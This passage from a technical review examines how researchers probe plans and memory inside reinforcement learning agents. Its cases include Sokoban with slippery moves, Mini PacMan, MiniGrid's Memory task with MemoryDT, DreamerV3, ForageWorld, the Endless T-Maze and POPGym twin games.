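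They also suggest drawing the random results in advance, making a plan for each draw, and taking the most common first action. Like QMDP, this method relies on knowledge that the agent will not have when it acts.

Of these changes, shorter plans are the least certain. A move planned 50 steps ahead will rarely happen on schedule, so the agent gains less from planning it precisely. But because the Sokoban plan is stored as arrows on a map, a slip of one square leaves nearly all the arrows for the boxes correct. The agent also has to look as far ahead as before to see that a push will make the level unsolvable. Its plan for the boxes may therefore stay long, while its plan for its own steps gets shorter.

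After an unexpected transition, FF-Replan makes a new plan from scratch, whereas the Sokoban network carries its old plan forward and edits it. A slip could leave the network with a partly outdated plan and only nine layers of computation to fix it before the next move. If so, extra thinking time should help more just after a slip than at other moments.

### Why a probe can fail on a perfect plan

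Random transitions also interfere with probing, the main tool for detecting plans. Bush and colleagues label each square with what the agent goes on to do there. Even if the agent's activations contained its plan perfectly and a probe read them without error, the probe's correct reading would count as a mistake whenever a slip forced the agent to do something else, because the label would be based on what the agent did instead of what it planned.

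In the worst case, the agent follows a completely different route after its first slip. The label for the j-th planned move then matches the plan with probability 0.95ʲ. On average, 76% of the labels match for a 10-move plan and 35% for a 50-move plan. In the best case, the agent steps straight back onto its route and nearly every label still matches. A real agent will fall between these cases, so the probe's score could drop a little or a lot without any change in how well the network represents its plan.

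Random transitions degrade the labels for distant moves most. Accuracy would therefore fall with distance as if the agent had learned to plan fewer moves ahead, which is one of the changes researchers would be looking for. Labels for the agent's own steps should also degrade more than labels for box pushes, because if the agent slips off its path and comes back onto a square from a different side, the label for that square changes but the boxes' routes do not.

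Noisy labels can harm a probe's training as well as its score. If most pushes planned for the distant future never happen, a probe trained on the outcomes will learn to predict "never" even when the activations encode the planned push. With less noise, the probe may learn the right directions and score badly only because the test labels are wrong.

The same ambiguity arises in language models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained only to predict text with versions later tuned on human feedback. Linear probes predicted the tuned models' own upcoming words more accurately. The tuned models may plan further ahead, and the paper presents other evidence that they do. But they also write more predictable text, which is easier to predict from the activations of any network that has information about it. When continuing their own text, the tuned models give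 their most probable next word (or part of a word) an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the untuned models.

There are at least three ways to make better labels for a slippery game:

- **Intended actions.** The experimenter records the action the agent chose instead of the one the game executed. This is easy, but it corrects only the move that slipped. Everything after that is still a response to the slip, so in the worst case the match for the tenth move rises only from 60% to 63%.
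- **Noise-free continuations.** At the moment of interest, the experimenter copies the game and the agent's recurrent state, switches off the slips in the copy and lets the agent finish the level there. The labels come from the copy. The agent may still change its mind later for its own reasons, as it can in ordinary Sokoban.
- **Repeated slippery continuations.** The experimenter runs many copies with the slips left on and records how often the agent moves in each direction at each square. The probe then has to predict these frequencies.

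Comparing the last two methods could help decide between the rival predictions. The network's activations should match the noise-free labels better if it plans as if moves will succeed, and the frequencies better if it forecasts where it is likely to end up, allowing for mishaps. The control probes on the bare board need the same labels, because chance also makes the future harder to predict from the board.

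### Ghosts in Mini PacMan

The closest existing evidence comes from Mini PacMan, a game with moving enemies. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues report preliminary results for a DRC(3,3) agent they trained on the game for 250 million steps. The agent moves through a random 13 × 13 maze and eats the food on every open square while ghosts chase it. After it eats one of four power pills, the ghosts flee for 20 turns and the agent can eat them. When the agent clears the maze, the food refills and new ghosts appear.

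The team first probed for Agent Approach Direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban, and found little evidence of it. After some experimentation, they found two concepts that probes could decode. One is which squares the agent will step off within the next 16 moves, and the other also includes the direction. A probe given a single square's activations did well on the concept without directions, and a 3 × 3 window barely improved it. The wider window helped a lot on the concept with directions. The network may therefore mark the squares it will visit without storing directions, or it may spread the directions over neighbouring squares, but the team could not tell which.

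The decoded plans formed connected paths that developed over time, as in Sokoban. But they usually led to a target such as a pill or an edible ghost, instead of extending to the end of the episode. The agent also rewrote large parts of its plans and seemed to consider several at once. The probes' scores were fairly low, and Bush and colleagues suspect that the probed concepts are "mere correlates" of the ones the agent uses.

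This is not clear evidence that uncertainty shortens plans, because the ghosts chase the agent with A* search, a standard method for finding short routes, rather than moving at random. The clearest element of chance is the number of ghosts, which the game draws at the start and again at each new level. The game also changes the dynamics and the task together, so it can't isolate the effect of chance, whereas Sokoban with slips could.

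The task alone may explain why the original concept failed. A Sokoban agent never returns to many squares, so their correct label is "never". In Mini PacMan, every open square has food, and the agent has to visit them all to clear a level. The label for a distant square may therefore describe a visit hundreds of moves away, which no agent would have reason to plan yet. The 16-move window removes those labels, but the researchers chose that number themselves and report no comparison with other windows, so it does not measure how far ahead the agent plans. The label problem probably also lowered the scores, since a plan revised whenever a ghost turns is a poor match for what the agent ends up doing.

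### Probabilities recovered from behaviour

Theorists have studied whether a capable agent has to know the game's probabilities. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in 2025 that anyone can reconstruct them from the choices of a sufficiently general agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends their theorem.

The theorem applies to games with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals such as "visit this square, then that one", and the depth n of a goal is the largest number of stages in it. Suppose that for every goal of depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. By querying the agent, an experimenter can then construct an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

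|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a move succeeds 95% of the time and an agent has δ = 0.1, the error at depth 201 is at most 0.023, so the estimated slip rate would be between 2.7% and 7.3%. At depth 21, the error could be as large as 0.073, which is too large to distinguish a slippery floor from a dry one.

The method in effect offers the agent bets. For example, the experimenter could set the goal "either go left first and then succeed in at most k of 20 attempts at the move being tested, or go right first and then succeed in more than k". The agent can't influence whether the attempts succeed, so it should choose the direction paired with the more likely result. At a success rate of 95%, the chance of more than 18 successes is 74%, and the chance of more than 19 is 36%. A good agent therefore goes right when k is 18 and left when k is 19, which suggests a success rate of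 roughly 18/20 to 19/20.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough to estimate the success rate. An optimal agent would rather bet on 58 successes in a row than on a single slip, but would prefer the slip to 59. Those two choices imply a success rate between about 94.97% and 95.04%.

The original theorem assumes an agent that never randomises and sees the whole state. Cifuentes removes the first assumption for agents with δ below 1/2. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing while achieving at least half the best possible success rate. The guarantee is weaker for agents that randomise, with the largest possible error rising from 0.023 to 0.043 in the example with depth 201.

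The result still holds if the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve them by wandering at random until the right events have happened, perhaps without ever knowing that they did. Only the agent's first decision, which side of the bet to pick, requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result fails for goals about what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the game. The result might also fail if there were a penalty for taking too long.

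We can conclude little about the Sokoban agents from these theorems. The theorems assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, but a bad push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable, so they exclude the slips that matter most. The agents also have a single goal and can't accept bets. Even for an agent that met the theorems' conditions, the method uses only the agent's choices, so it doesn't show where the network stores a probability or whether a probe could read it. If every training level had the same 5% slip rate, the network could build that rate into its weights and wouldn't need to represent it in its activations. To probe for the slip rate, researchers would need agents trained on levels where the rate varies.

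FF-Replan also shows that an agent can handle chance well without being general in the theorem's sense. The later version discards every probability before it plans. If offered one of these bets, it would treat both sides as achievable and pick the one with the shorter plan, so nobody could infer from its choices how often moves fail. It still did better in the competitions than most of the planners that took probabilities into account. An agent that solves most levels of slippery Sokoban might likewise have no estimate of the slip rate.

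## What has been found inside agents that must remember?

Researchers have looked inside a few agents that must act on something they saw earlier and can no longer see, a need that a slippery floor does not create in Sokoban. In the clearest case, they found how a network represents one remembered object and reversed the network's choice by editing that representation. Researchers have not traced a remembered fact from the first observation to the final move in as much detail as they have traced the Sokoban agent's plan. Most of the tasks also combine the memory demand with a restricted view, a moving frame of reference or chance, so it is hard to tell what shaped the mechanism.

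### Two ways to keep a fact

A gated recurrent network, such as an LSTM, keeps a stored number by multiplying it at every update by a factor f, which its forget gate sets. The gate usually computes f from an input x as 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), so f can approach 1 but never reach it. If the network writes nothing new, the number shrinks as follows:

| Factor f | Gate input x | Left after 30 updates | After 100 | After 300 |
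|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4% | 0.003% | Practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A DRC(3,3) agent updates its recurrent state three times per move, so it makes 300 updates in 100 moves. With the forget gate f at 0.99, it would retain 5% of a stored number after 100 moves, whereas an LSTM that updates once per move would retain 37%.

A faded number may still be useful. If +1 stands for "left" and −1 for "right", the sign stays the same as the number shrinks, and a later layer can amplify the number unless other activity obscures it. Fading also makes it harder for the network to learn to store a clue, because the gradient that trains it to do so shrinks by the same factor as it passes back through time along this path. At 0.99 per step, about 8% of the gradient is left after 250 steps. This may be partly why the LSTM agents of Ni and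 colleagues began to fail at that length.

A network can also keep a fact by refreshing it at each step. In the update c ← 0.9c + 0.2 tanh(c), the factor 0.9 alone would leave almost nothing of the starting value after 50 updates, but the second term replenishes it. A starting value of 1 climbs to about 1.92 and stays there, and a starting value of −1 falls to about −1.92. If an experimenter made a small edit to this memory, later updates would undo it, so the edit would have to push the number past zero to change the fact.

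A transformer doesn't have to carry the fact forward. Its window contains the recent observations, and attention lets the current step draw on any of them. The network gives each earlier position j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The current step then receives information from each position in proportion to that position's weight. If one old observation has score s and m others have score 0, the old observation gets 90% of the weight when s equals ln(9m), which is 6.8 for 100 others and 9.1 for 1,000. Retrieving an observation after ten times as many steps therefore requires a score 2.3 higher. The gate input of a recurrent network has to rise by about the same amount to hold a number ten times longer, so neither design has a clear advantage in precision. The transformer is limited more sharply by its window, because it can't directly retrieve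 an observation that has dropped out.

The two designs should leave different traces for an analyst. These are inferences from the mechanisms:

| Test between seeing the clue and using it | Gated recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the newest activations | The fact should be there at every step | The fact may be absent until the step that needs it |
| Erase the newest activations once | The fact is gone | Little effect, because the old observation is still in the window |
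| Look for how the decision uses the fact | Weights that read the recurrent state | Attention from the decision step to the old observation |

### One object in MiniGrid's Memory task

MiniGrid is a library of small grid-world tasks. In its Memory task, the agent starts next to a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction. It walks down a corridor to a junction that has a key on one side and a ball on the other, and earns a reward for going to the object that matches the instruction. The agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of the grid and is always in the middle of the patch's bottom row, so the scene shifts when it walks and rotates when it turns. Only the instruction and the arrangement of the two targets vary, which makes four versions of the task. The best route is four steps forward, a turn and another step.

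In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) examined MemoryDT, a decision transformer that plays this task. It reads an episode as a repeating sequence of three tokens (observation, action and reward-to-go) and predicts each next action. The reward-to-go is the reward the agent should still collect. MemoryDT learned by imitation and never tried an action of its own during training, though researchers usually classify this method as offline reinforcement learning. Its 24,000 training episodes came from a recurrent agent that had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. In two thirds of them, that agent chose its actions much more randomly than usual, so the data include failures and detours. When the reward-to-go is high, MemoryDT imitates successful episodes, and when it is 0, the model often walks to the wrong object.

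Bloom had previously studied a smaller decision transformer, mainly with attribution and ablations. For MemoryDT, he and Bailey began with the input layer, which has a learned vector of 256 numbers for every possible item, such as a key on the square to the agent's left. The layer adds up the vectors of all the items in view, but doesn't mark any object as the instruction. The same key is to the agent's left at the start but several squares ahead if the agent turns round in the corridor, so its vector changes.

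After training, the vectors for a key and a ball on the same square tended to be nearly opposite, presumably because a square can't contain both. Items that often appear together had similar vectors. The vectors for the instruction formed a group, even though they belonged to different squares of the view. Bloom and Bailey applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for about 60% of the variation in this group and separated keys from balls wherever they appeared.

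They found no direction for the targets as general as the one for the instruction. The network had one direction for the targets as seen from the start and another for the same targets seen from the end of the corridor. On a board with a fixed frame, a target keeps its square, so this split would have no reason to arise. The network's representation of the targets therefore still depended partly on the moving view, while its representation of the instruction did not.

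To test the instruction direction, Bloom and Bailey added decoys to the first observation. If the instruction was a key, they added the vectors for two balls, on squares of the agent's view where the instruction would appear only if the agent were elsewhere in the corridor. No training episode contained such a combination. They measured how far the decoys shifted the model's preference between left and right, compared with replacing the key with a ball. Two decoys usually produced 80% to 90% of the shift that replacing the key did, and at most 92%. A single decoy had about half the effect of two in roughly half the cases and much less in others.

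They then changed the activations along the instruction direction without adding any decoys. The preference between left and right changed almost as it had with the decoys, so the decoys seem to work through this one direction. The decoys also worked on a second network trained on the same episodes. But with one of the two target arrangements and a high reward-to-go, reversing the direction did not reverse the model's preference. MemoryDT therefore only approximates the correct rule, which is to turn one way if the instruction matches the left-hand target and the other way if it doesn't.

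A transformer computes its next action from the whole window, so the edited first observation is also the agent's memory of the instruction. In another test on MemoryDT, Bloom used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which ones account for a difference in behaviour. When the two runs had different instructions, the relevant information went straight from the first observation to the last one before the turn. This is how a transformer would be expected to retrieve information. Bloom could not explain the result of patching the reward-to-go.

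The agent's first observation shows both the instruction and the distant targets, so the network could compute the correct turn there and later retrieve that instead of the instruction. Editing the instruction would reverse the agent's choice in either case. A better test, which Bloom and Bailey do not report, would swap the two targets only in the later observations. The agent would then change its turn only if the network had stored the instruction.

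MemoryDT also sometimes behaves as if it had forgotten the instruction. In one version of the task, with a high reward-to-go, it hesitates at the junction, turns round until the instruction is in view, and then goes to the correct object. But when Bloom set the reward-to-go to 0 in the same situation, the model turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it apparently already had the information it needed. The training episodes include many detours, and the model may look back because the recorded agent did. Looking back is therefore poor evidence that a model trained by imitation is seeking information.

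Bloom and Bailey are fairly confident in their basic results but less sure that they extend to other networks. They had not yet worked out which later parts of the network use the instruction direction, or why the choice sometimes fails to reverse. The task combines hidden information with a memory demand and has no random transitions. Because the view also moves with the agent, the two separate target directions can't be attributed to memory or hidden squares. The readable features are also hard to attribute to the task, since the designers had already divided the input into objects and positions. That may be why four versions were enough to produce such features, whereas networks trained on pixels in CoinRun needed thousands of levels.

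### Small memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning agent with a recurrent state. It learns a model that predicts its environment, then improves its policy on episodes that the model generates. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025), a workshop paper, reports that small subnetworks store the agent's memory and act on it. The smallest subnetwork kept full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters.

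The method is a form of differentiable circuit extraction, which generally multiplies each weight by its own mask value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent lowers as many mask values as possible while preserving performance, and each weight is then either kept or removed. Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

The circuits appeared early in training, and applying their masks to undertrained agents improved those agents, so the masks themselves contain some of the skill. Choosing 16,000 weights out of 10 million can encode about 170,000 bits, far more than a simple memory task requires. The search could therefore build a working solution out of weights that the full network used differently. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the performance comes from the search. Removing the circuit from the full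 agent would test whether the agent's memory depends on it.

A circuit may also be small because there was little to remember. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) tested how much of a maze's layout a probe could recover from recurrent models, including the one used by earlier Dreamer agents. In 9 × 9 mazes, a baseline without memory got 80.8% of the wall squares right, because few squares differ between layouts. The models did better but were far from perfect, and in 15 × 15 mazes they barely beat the baseline for walls. A probe may fail here because the network never stored the layout, not because the stored layout is hard to decode.

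Any agent that must remember something it cannot see faces both hidden information and a memory demand. The Sokoban agents also learned no predictive model of their environment, whereas DreamerV3 did. The compact circuits might therefore come from the memory task, the training method or the pressure of the extraction itself. Separating these would require a version of the same task that displays the remembered fact.

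### Position in a foraging agent

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a game built to resemble animal foraging. The agent sees a 9 × 11 window around itself, about 1% of the 96 × 96 arena, so most of what it might remember is out of view. It has to eat, drink and sleep while predators pursue it. Its food is cows that wander away from fixed starting points. The agent can temporarily exhaust a patch, so it has to leave and come back later. Each episode has a new arena.

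The agent has a 512-unit GRU, a gated recurrent layer somewhat simpler than an LSTM. It trained for 3 billion steps and earned the most reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy all above half. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained most agents to report their position relative to the starting point, which the game never shows them. To work out this position, an agent has to add up its own movements.

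The agents began each episode by looping out from the start and back, then increasingly travelled directly between patches they had already found. Agents without a recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Memory therefore matters in this game, but the comparison doesn't show what the agents remember.

The researchers trained linear decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions from its present recurrent state. They trained each decoder on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They worked across different arenas, probably because every arena has the same size and orientation. The researchers could not decode position relative to the agent's own body.

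When the ForageWorld agents were trained without the objective for reporting position, the accuracy of decoding position from their recurrent state fell to chance. The agents also performed worse, but only in large arenas. Reward alone therefore did not produce a readable representation of position. Kuo and colleagues similarly found readable beliefs mainly in agents that had an extra prediction module. However, the reward-only ForageWorld agents still played fairly well, so they may have stored information about places in a form these decoders couldn't read.

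The extra objective did not include past and future positions, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the ability to decode them as a sign of memory and planning. However, their baseline used only the average distance the agent moves, so it does not rule out a simpler explanation. An agent at the edge of the arena can only move inwards, and these agents often returned to the start. They also spent about a quarter of their time asleep, when they don't move. A decoder given only the present position and whether the agent was asleep could therefore predict something about the future even if the agent had no plan. It could also predict something about the past, since the agent was recently near its present position. A control decoder given the present position, the last few moves and the agent's food, water and energy levels would show how much the recurrent state adds.

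Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article with the same title, go further and write that the agent plans its return to food patches up to hundreds of steps ahead. Their evidence is behavioural. In a statistical model of 7,978 choices, agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and slightly avoided those with more predators. This suggests that the agents remember something about individual patches. But the model covers choices 50 steps before the agent ate, and the decoding results extend only to about 100 steps. An agent can also prefer a recent patch without having planned the visit long before.

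Removing 90% of the agent's weights during training left performance about the same but made the position decoders moderately more accurate. How readable the recurrent state is can therefore depend on choices that have nothing to do with the game. The researchers also hid the part of the view behind the agent. These agents explored farther earlier in training, but the paper reports only their behaviour, so we don't know how the extra hidden squares affected the recurrent state.

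ForageWorld combines hidden surroundings, moving animals, long memory demands and a view centred on the agent. Its world is also much larger than Sokoban's, and the agent has several competing needs. Even a perfect account of this agent would not show which of these features produced its mechanism. Position was not found without the extra objective, but this doesn't show that hidden squares make agents harder to interpret, because there was no ForageWorld agent with a full view of the world for comparison.

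### Memories that contain finished work

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, give the most detailed account of how an agent-like network turns old observations into a choice. They trained a three-layer transformer to find its way in environments it had never seen. The network receives a record of exploration it did not carry out itself, in which each entry, or memory token, contains a place, an action, the next place and any reward. It then receives its current place and must choose the best next action. Each place has a random code that changes between environments, so the network must work out the layout from the record. This network too learned by supervision, from correct actions supplied during training, instead of by collecting reward.

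One set of tasks used a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in an unknown square. After the reward had appeared once in the record, the network scored close to the best possible. It also found shortcuts through squares missing from the record in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random actions.

Fang and Rajan found little sign that their agent plans a path when it takes shortcuts, although the behavior looks like planning. A path planner should draw on the squares between the agent and the goal when it decides, but the network still chose correctly when they blocked attention to the memory tokens for those squares. In the second layer, it did need the tokens for squares near its current position and near the goal. By that layer, linear decoders could read the agent's coordinates and the angle to the goal. The network seems to arrange the places on an internal map, compute the direction of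 the goal and move that way. This works in an open grid but would fail in a maze with walls.

Their other tasks did use mazes, shaped like branching trees. The test maze has 127 places. At only six of them, the ones on the path from the root down to the reward, is it best to take the left or right branch. Everywhere else, the agent should go back towards the root or, at the reward, stay put. The network learned to go back by default and handled the six exceptions in three stages:

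1. The memory tokens exchange information with one another, which links separate steps into the path between root and reward.
2. Tokens on that path acquire a mark that a linear decoder can read. The marks become readable first near the two ends of the path and later in the middle.
3. When the agent has to choose, the last layer looks up the tokens that mention its current place. If one has the mark, the network takes the branch it indicates.

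To test the last stage, Fang and Rajan let the final layer attend only to tokens that mentioned the current place. This did not affect the network's choice, but performance fell when they restricted attention further to tokens that lacked the mark. The marks therefore seem to matter, and the network does most of its path-finding before it looks up the answer.

The memory tokens complicate the distinction between storage and workspace because they hold what happened during exploration and, by the last layer, also the results of a computation over the whole record. An analyst who treated them as a plain list of old observations would look for a planning process at the moment of choice and find almost none. The wipe-and-wait test for recurrent agents also needs a different form here. An experimenter could stop the memory tokens from attending to one another but leave each original entry intact.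 If the network then failed, that would suggest it relies on stored results as well as stored facts, although such an abrupt change might make it fail for other reasons.

The tasks require the network to remember hundreds of entries and to work out the layout and the goal from that record, while the transitions within each environment are fixed. Both sets of tasks place similar demands on memory, but the network learned an internal map in one and marked paths in the other. The shape of the environment must therefore strongly influence the mechanism, so an explanation of one memory task may be of little use in understanding the next. Fang and Rajan trained five networks for their main results and analysed the best one in detail.

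### Replacing an old fact

All the arithmetic so far assumes that a fact stays true. This would hold for the walls on a partly hidden Sokoban board, but not for the food in ForageWorld. When a fact changes, good retention can become a handicap. Suppose a network stores clues in a single number, adding +1 for "left" or −1 for "right" and multiplying the number by 0.99 at every step. It reads "left" at the start of two ten-step corridors in a row, then "right" at the start of a third. The number is then 1.72 − 1 = 0.72, which is still positive, so the agent would turn left.

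Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. Their Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors, each with a new clue that replaces the last. They compared an LSTM agent, a transformer, a network without memory, and agents with two special memory designs. Fast and Forgetful Memory keeps a set of traces that fade exponentially, and Stable Hadamard Memory strengthens and weakens parts of a stored matrix. The results below are average success rates over ten training runs, with corridors of ten steps or of random lengths up to ten.

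| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | Transformer | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 84% | 43% | 50% |
| 3, fixed length | 100% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 16% |
| 10, fixed length | 83% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 1, random length | 100% | 100% | 91% | 57% | 24% |
| 3, random length | 98% | 0% | 6% | 16% | 0% |
| 10, random length | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

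The clearest result is in the rows with random lengths, where both special memories could keep one clue reliably but failed when they had to replace it twice. The extra chances to make a mistake in more corridors can't explain the whole drop, because an agent that was right 91% of the time in each corridor would still complete three in about 75% of episodes.

A steady rate of fading may explain why random corridor lengths are so difficult. If every corridor has ten steps, multiplying by 0.93 at each step cuts an old clue by about half before the next one arrives, so the newest clue always outweighs the older ones combined. But after three one-step corridors with "left" clues, what remains of them adds up to 2.6, which outweighs a new "right" of −1. An LSTM can avoid this by dropping f to nearly 0 when a clue appears and raising it to nearly 1 afterwards. Fast and Forgetful Memory is more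 elaborate than a single fading number, so this is only a possible explanation.

Shchendrigin and colleagues also attribute the LSTM's success to its gates. In their comparison, a plain recurrent network without gates managed few of the variations, a GRU managed more and the LSTM did best. But they did not record the gates' values. An analyst could check whether the forget gate f falls at each new clue, then hold it near 1 at that moment and see whether the agent follows the old clue.

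The transformer's results are weak evidence about its ability to replace remembered facts, because it failed even with a single corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it trained poorly because rewards were rare. On another simple task with frequent rewards, it succeeded every time, whereas the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time. The transformers in Ni and colleagues' single T-Maze did far better, so the failure probably comes from this training setup rather than from transformers in general.

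The Endless T-Maze requires memory and hides information but involves little chance, since corridor lengths may vary but moves always work. A harder task, Color-Cubes, adds chance. Three coloured cubes lie on a 5 × 5 grid, and the agent has to go to the cube of a given colour while the other cubes may jump to new squares. The agent sees the colours only at certain moments. In the two versions with several cubes, every kind of agent failed in every test. These versions have all three conditions that Sokoban lacks, but they produced no trained agent worth explaining. The failures also don't show which condition made the task too hard, because the simple version has only one cube and the agent never has to update what it remembers about it.

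Agents sometimes need to modify a remembered fact rather than replace it. Panov (2026), in *ALER*, describes a version of MiniGrid's Memory task in which symbols along the agent's path can invert, cancel or reset the remembered clue, or repeat an earlier change. Several existing agents did worst on combinations of symbols that require more distinct memory states. The paper's new agent, which adds a set of separate memory slots to an LSTM, beat an ordinary LSTM agent in eight of ten image-based versions.

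An inverting symbol would also be a good test for the kind of feature found in MemoryDT. The network might reverse the stored clue when the symbol appears, or keep the original clue and store the symbol separately until the junction. Both strategies lead to the same turn. The output of a probe for the original clue would flip after the symbol in the first case but not in the second, so an analyst who tested for only one strategy could mistake a successful update for a lost memory.

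## What have comparisons shown that change one condition and keep the game fixed?

Most memory tasks combine conditions that researchers can separate by training the same network on two versions of a game that differ in one respect. Several groups have done this, mostly to compare scores. Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly an agent's estimates depend on earlier observations, and found that agents rely on them even when the whole game is visible.

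### Ten games in two versions

The POPGym Arcade benchmark contains ten small games, each with a fully visible and a partly hidden version. The two versions, called environment twins, have the same rules and dynamics but show the agent different pictures. The pictures are the same size and the agent has the same five actions, so one network can play both versions or switch between them during an episode. Such comparisons are harder to make in other games. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) notes that in its own MiniGrid comparison, replacing the agent's local view with the whole grid also changes the coordinates.

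The games hide different things. In BattleShip, the agent sees a hit or miss marker only for the square under its cursor. Navigator shows the treasure and the explosives only in the first frame. In Skittles, each falling block has a 50% chance of being visible in any frame. An agent that kept every frame could nearly always reconstruct the visible version. For example, a Skittles block takes 11 steps to reach the agent, so its chance of appearing at least once is 1 − 0.5¹¹, or 99.95%.

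The hidden version of each pair therefore adds hidden information and a memory demand together. An agent with perfect memory would be able to recover everything hidden from earlier frames, so these pairs can't show how an agent deals with a hidden fact that no earlier frame revealed.

Wang and colleagues trained seven memory designs on every game at three levels of difficulty, with five training runs each. Most of the networks learned by Q-learning, which estimates the return Q(s, a) that will follow each action. An extra connection carried the current frame past the memory to the output layers, so an agent could learn to ignore its memory. The results below are average returns at the easiest level for the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), which had the best overall score, and for a network without memory.

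| Game | LRU, visible | LRU, partly hidden | No memory, visible | No memory, partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| BattleShip | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Skittles | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Navigator | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.88 | −0.20 |
| Tetris | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

Hiding information barely reduced the LRU's return in BattleShip but cut it by about half in Navigator, where the LRU has to remember a layout and also keep track of its own position. At the hardest level of BattleShip, the LRU did better with information hidden (0.60) than with it visible (0.47), though it is unclear why.

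### Separating the cost of memory from the cost of hiding

Two measures split these scores into parts. The Observability Gap is the return an agent with memory loses when the game hides information:

Gap = (return with memory, visible) − (return with memory, hidden)

The Memory Bias is the effect of adding memory when the game doesn't require any:

Bias = (return with memory, visible) − (return without memory, visible)

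Combining the two gives

(return with memory, hidden) = (return without memory, visible) + Bias − Gap

Averaged over the games, the Memory Bias was negative for every design, so memory made the agents worse at visible games. The effect was most extreme in Tetris, where all seven designs scored about −0.99 at the easiest level and the network without memory scored −0.23, a Bias of −0.76. Larger networks didn't solve the problem. In tests on BattleShip and MineSweeper, making the memory more complex tended to narrow the Gap but worsen the Bias.

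Wang and colleagues compare two of the designs to show that nearly equal scores can hide different strengths and weaknesses. On the hidden versions, the Gated Delta Network (GDN) averaged 0.469 and MinGRU, a simplified GRU, averaged 0.471. GDN's Gap was 0.090 smaller, but its Bias was 0.091 more negative. Since the return without memory is the same for both, the equation puts GDN 0.091 − 0.090 = 0.001 behind, which matches the reported 0.002 up to rounding. They conclude that GDN is better at recovering hidden information but suffers more from other problems that memory brings.

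This conclusion needs an assumption. Since the two designs did equally well on the hidden versions, GDN's smaller Gap comes almost entirely from its lower scores on the visible ones. It is evidence of better memory only if whatever held GDN back in the visible games held it back as much in the hidden ones. The results for single games point both ways:

| Game | Design | Visible | Partly hidden | Gap |
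|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hardest level | GDN | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, hardest level | MinGRU | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Navigator, easiest level | GDN | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Navigator, easiest level | MinGRU | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

In CartPole, GDN clearly handles hidden information better. In Navigator, it has the smaller Gap only because it barely learned the visible game. In Tetris, every design has a Gap of about zero for the same reason. Anyone comparing circuits between twins should therefore first check that the agent plays the visible one well.

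### Old frames in visible games

In a fully visible game, the current frame contains everything the agent needs to estimate its future reward. To see whether trained agents rely on that frame alone, Wang and colleagues defined the recall density. They take the value estimates at the end of a stretch of play and calculate how much each would change if the pixels of an earlier frame oₜ changed slightly. This is the gradient of Q with respect to oₜ. Each frame's share of the total is

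δ(t) = ‖∇Q with respect to oₜ‖ ÷ Σᵢ ‖∇Q with respect to oᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values over all the pixels, and the gradients are summed over the possible actions. Averaging δ over many episodes avoids relying on a few striking examples.

In the visible games, the whole density should lie on the latest frame, but frames from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial share in every game and with every memory design. This happened even though a connection lets the network bypass its memory. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. They also found it with two other training algorithms. The agents they examined most closely had stopped improving, so incomplete training alone does not explain it.

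They suggest that the network has overfitted to the episodes its own policy produces. This is plausible because an agent with a settled policy tends to reach a given position by similar routes. Earlier frames then predict the present one, so a network that estimates the value partly from earlier frames makes no more errors in training than one that uses only the present frame.

The Sokoban agents suggest that some smearing may come from useful planning. A DRC agent builds its plan over several moves, so its decision depends on earlier frames even though the board is visible. The recall density would count that dependence as smearing, although wiping the plan makes the agent much worse. But planning cannot explain all of the results. The smearing remained in a test on visible CartPole where Wang and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that the network had to predict only the immediate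 reward and had nothing to plan.

### The effect of one odd frame

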